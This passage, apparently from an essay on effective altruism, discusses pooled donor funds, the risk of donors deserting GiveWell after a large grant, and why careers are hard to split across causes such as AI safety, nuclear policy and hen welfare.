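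Rethink Priorities answers that a gift to its fund becomes part of a "megadonor" that takes such effects into account. So far that megadonor has distributed less than a thousandth of what Coefficient Giving has committed to GiveWell for 2026. Until it is far larger, how it divides its money will have little influence on the overall balance between causes.

Concentrating donations is risky if many donors react to the same news. A commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell* suggested that GiveWell's other supporters could fund different health work that year and return later. Another objected that this treats GiveWell's budget as fixed, when more donations would let it make more grants. If everyone left at once, programmes that still needed money could go without it, so a donor should consider both how much a charity has just received and how much more it can use.

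Careers are also hard to split between the causes. Someone who spends two days a week on AI safety, two on nuclear policy and one on hen welfare will probably be less useful in each than someone who spends years learning that field. The movement can still cover all three if different people choose different causes.
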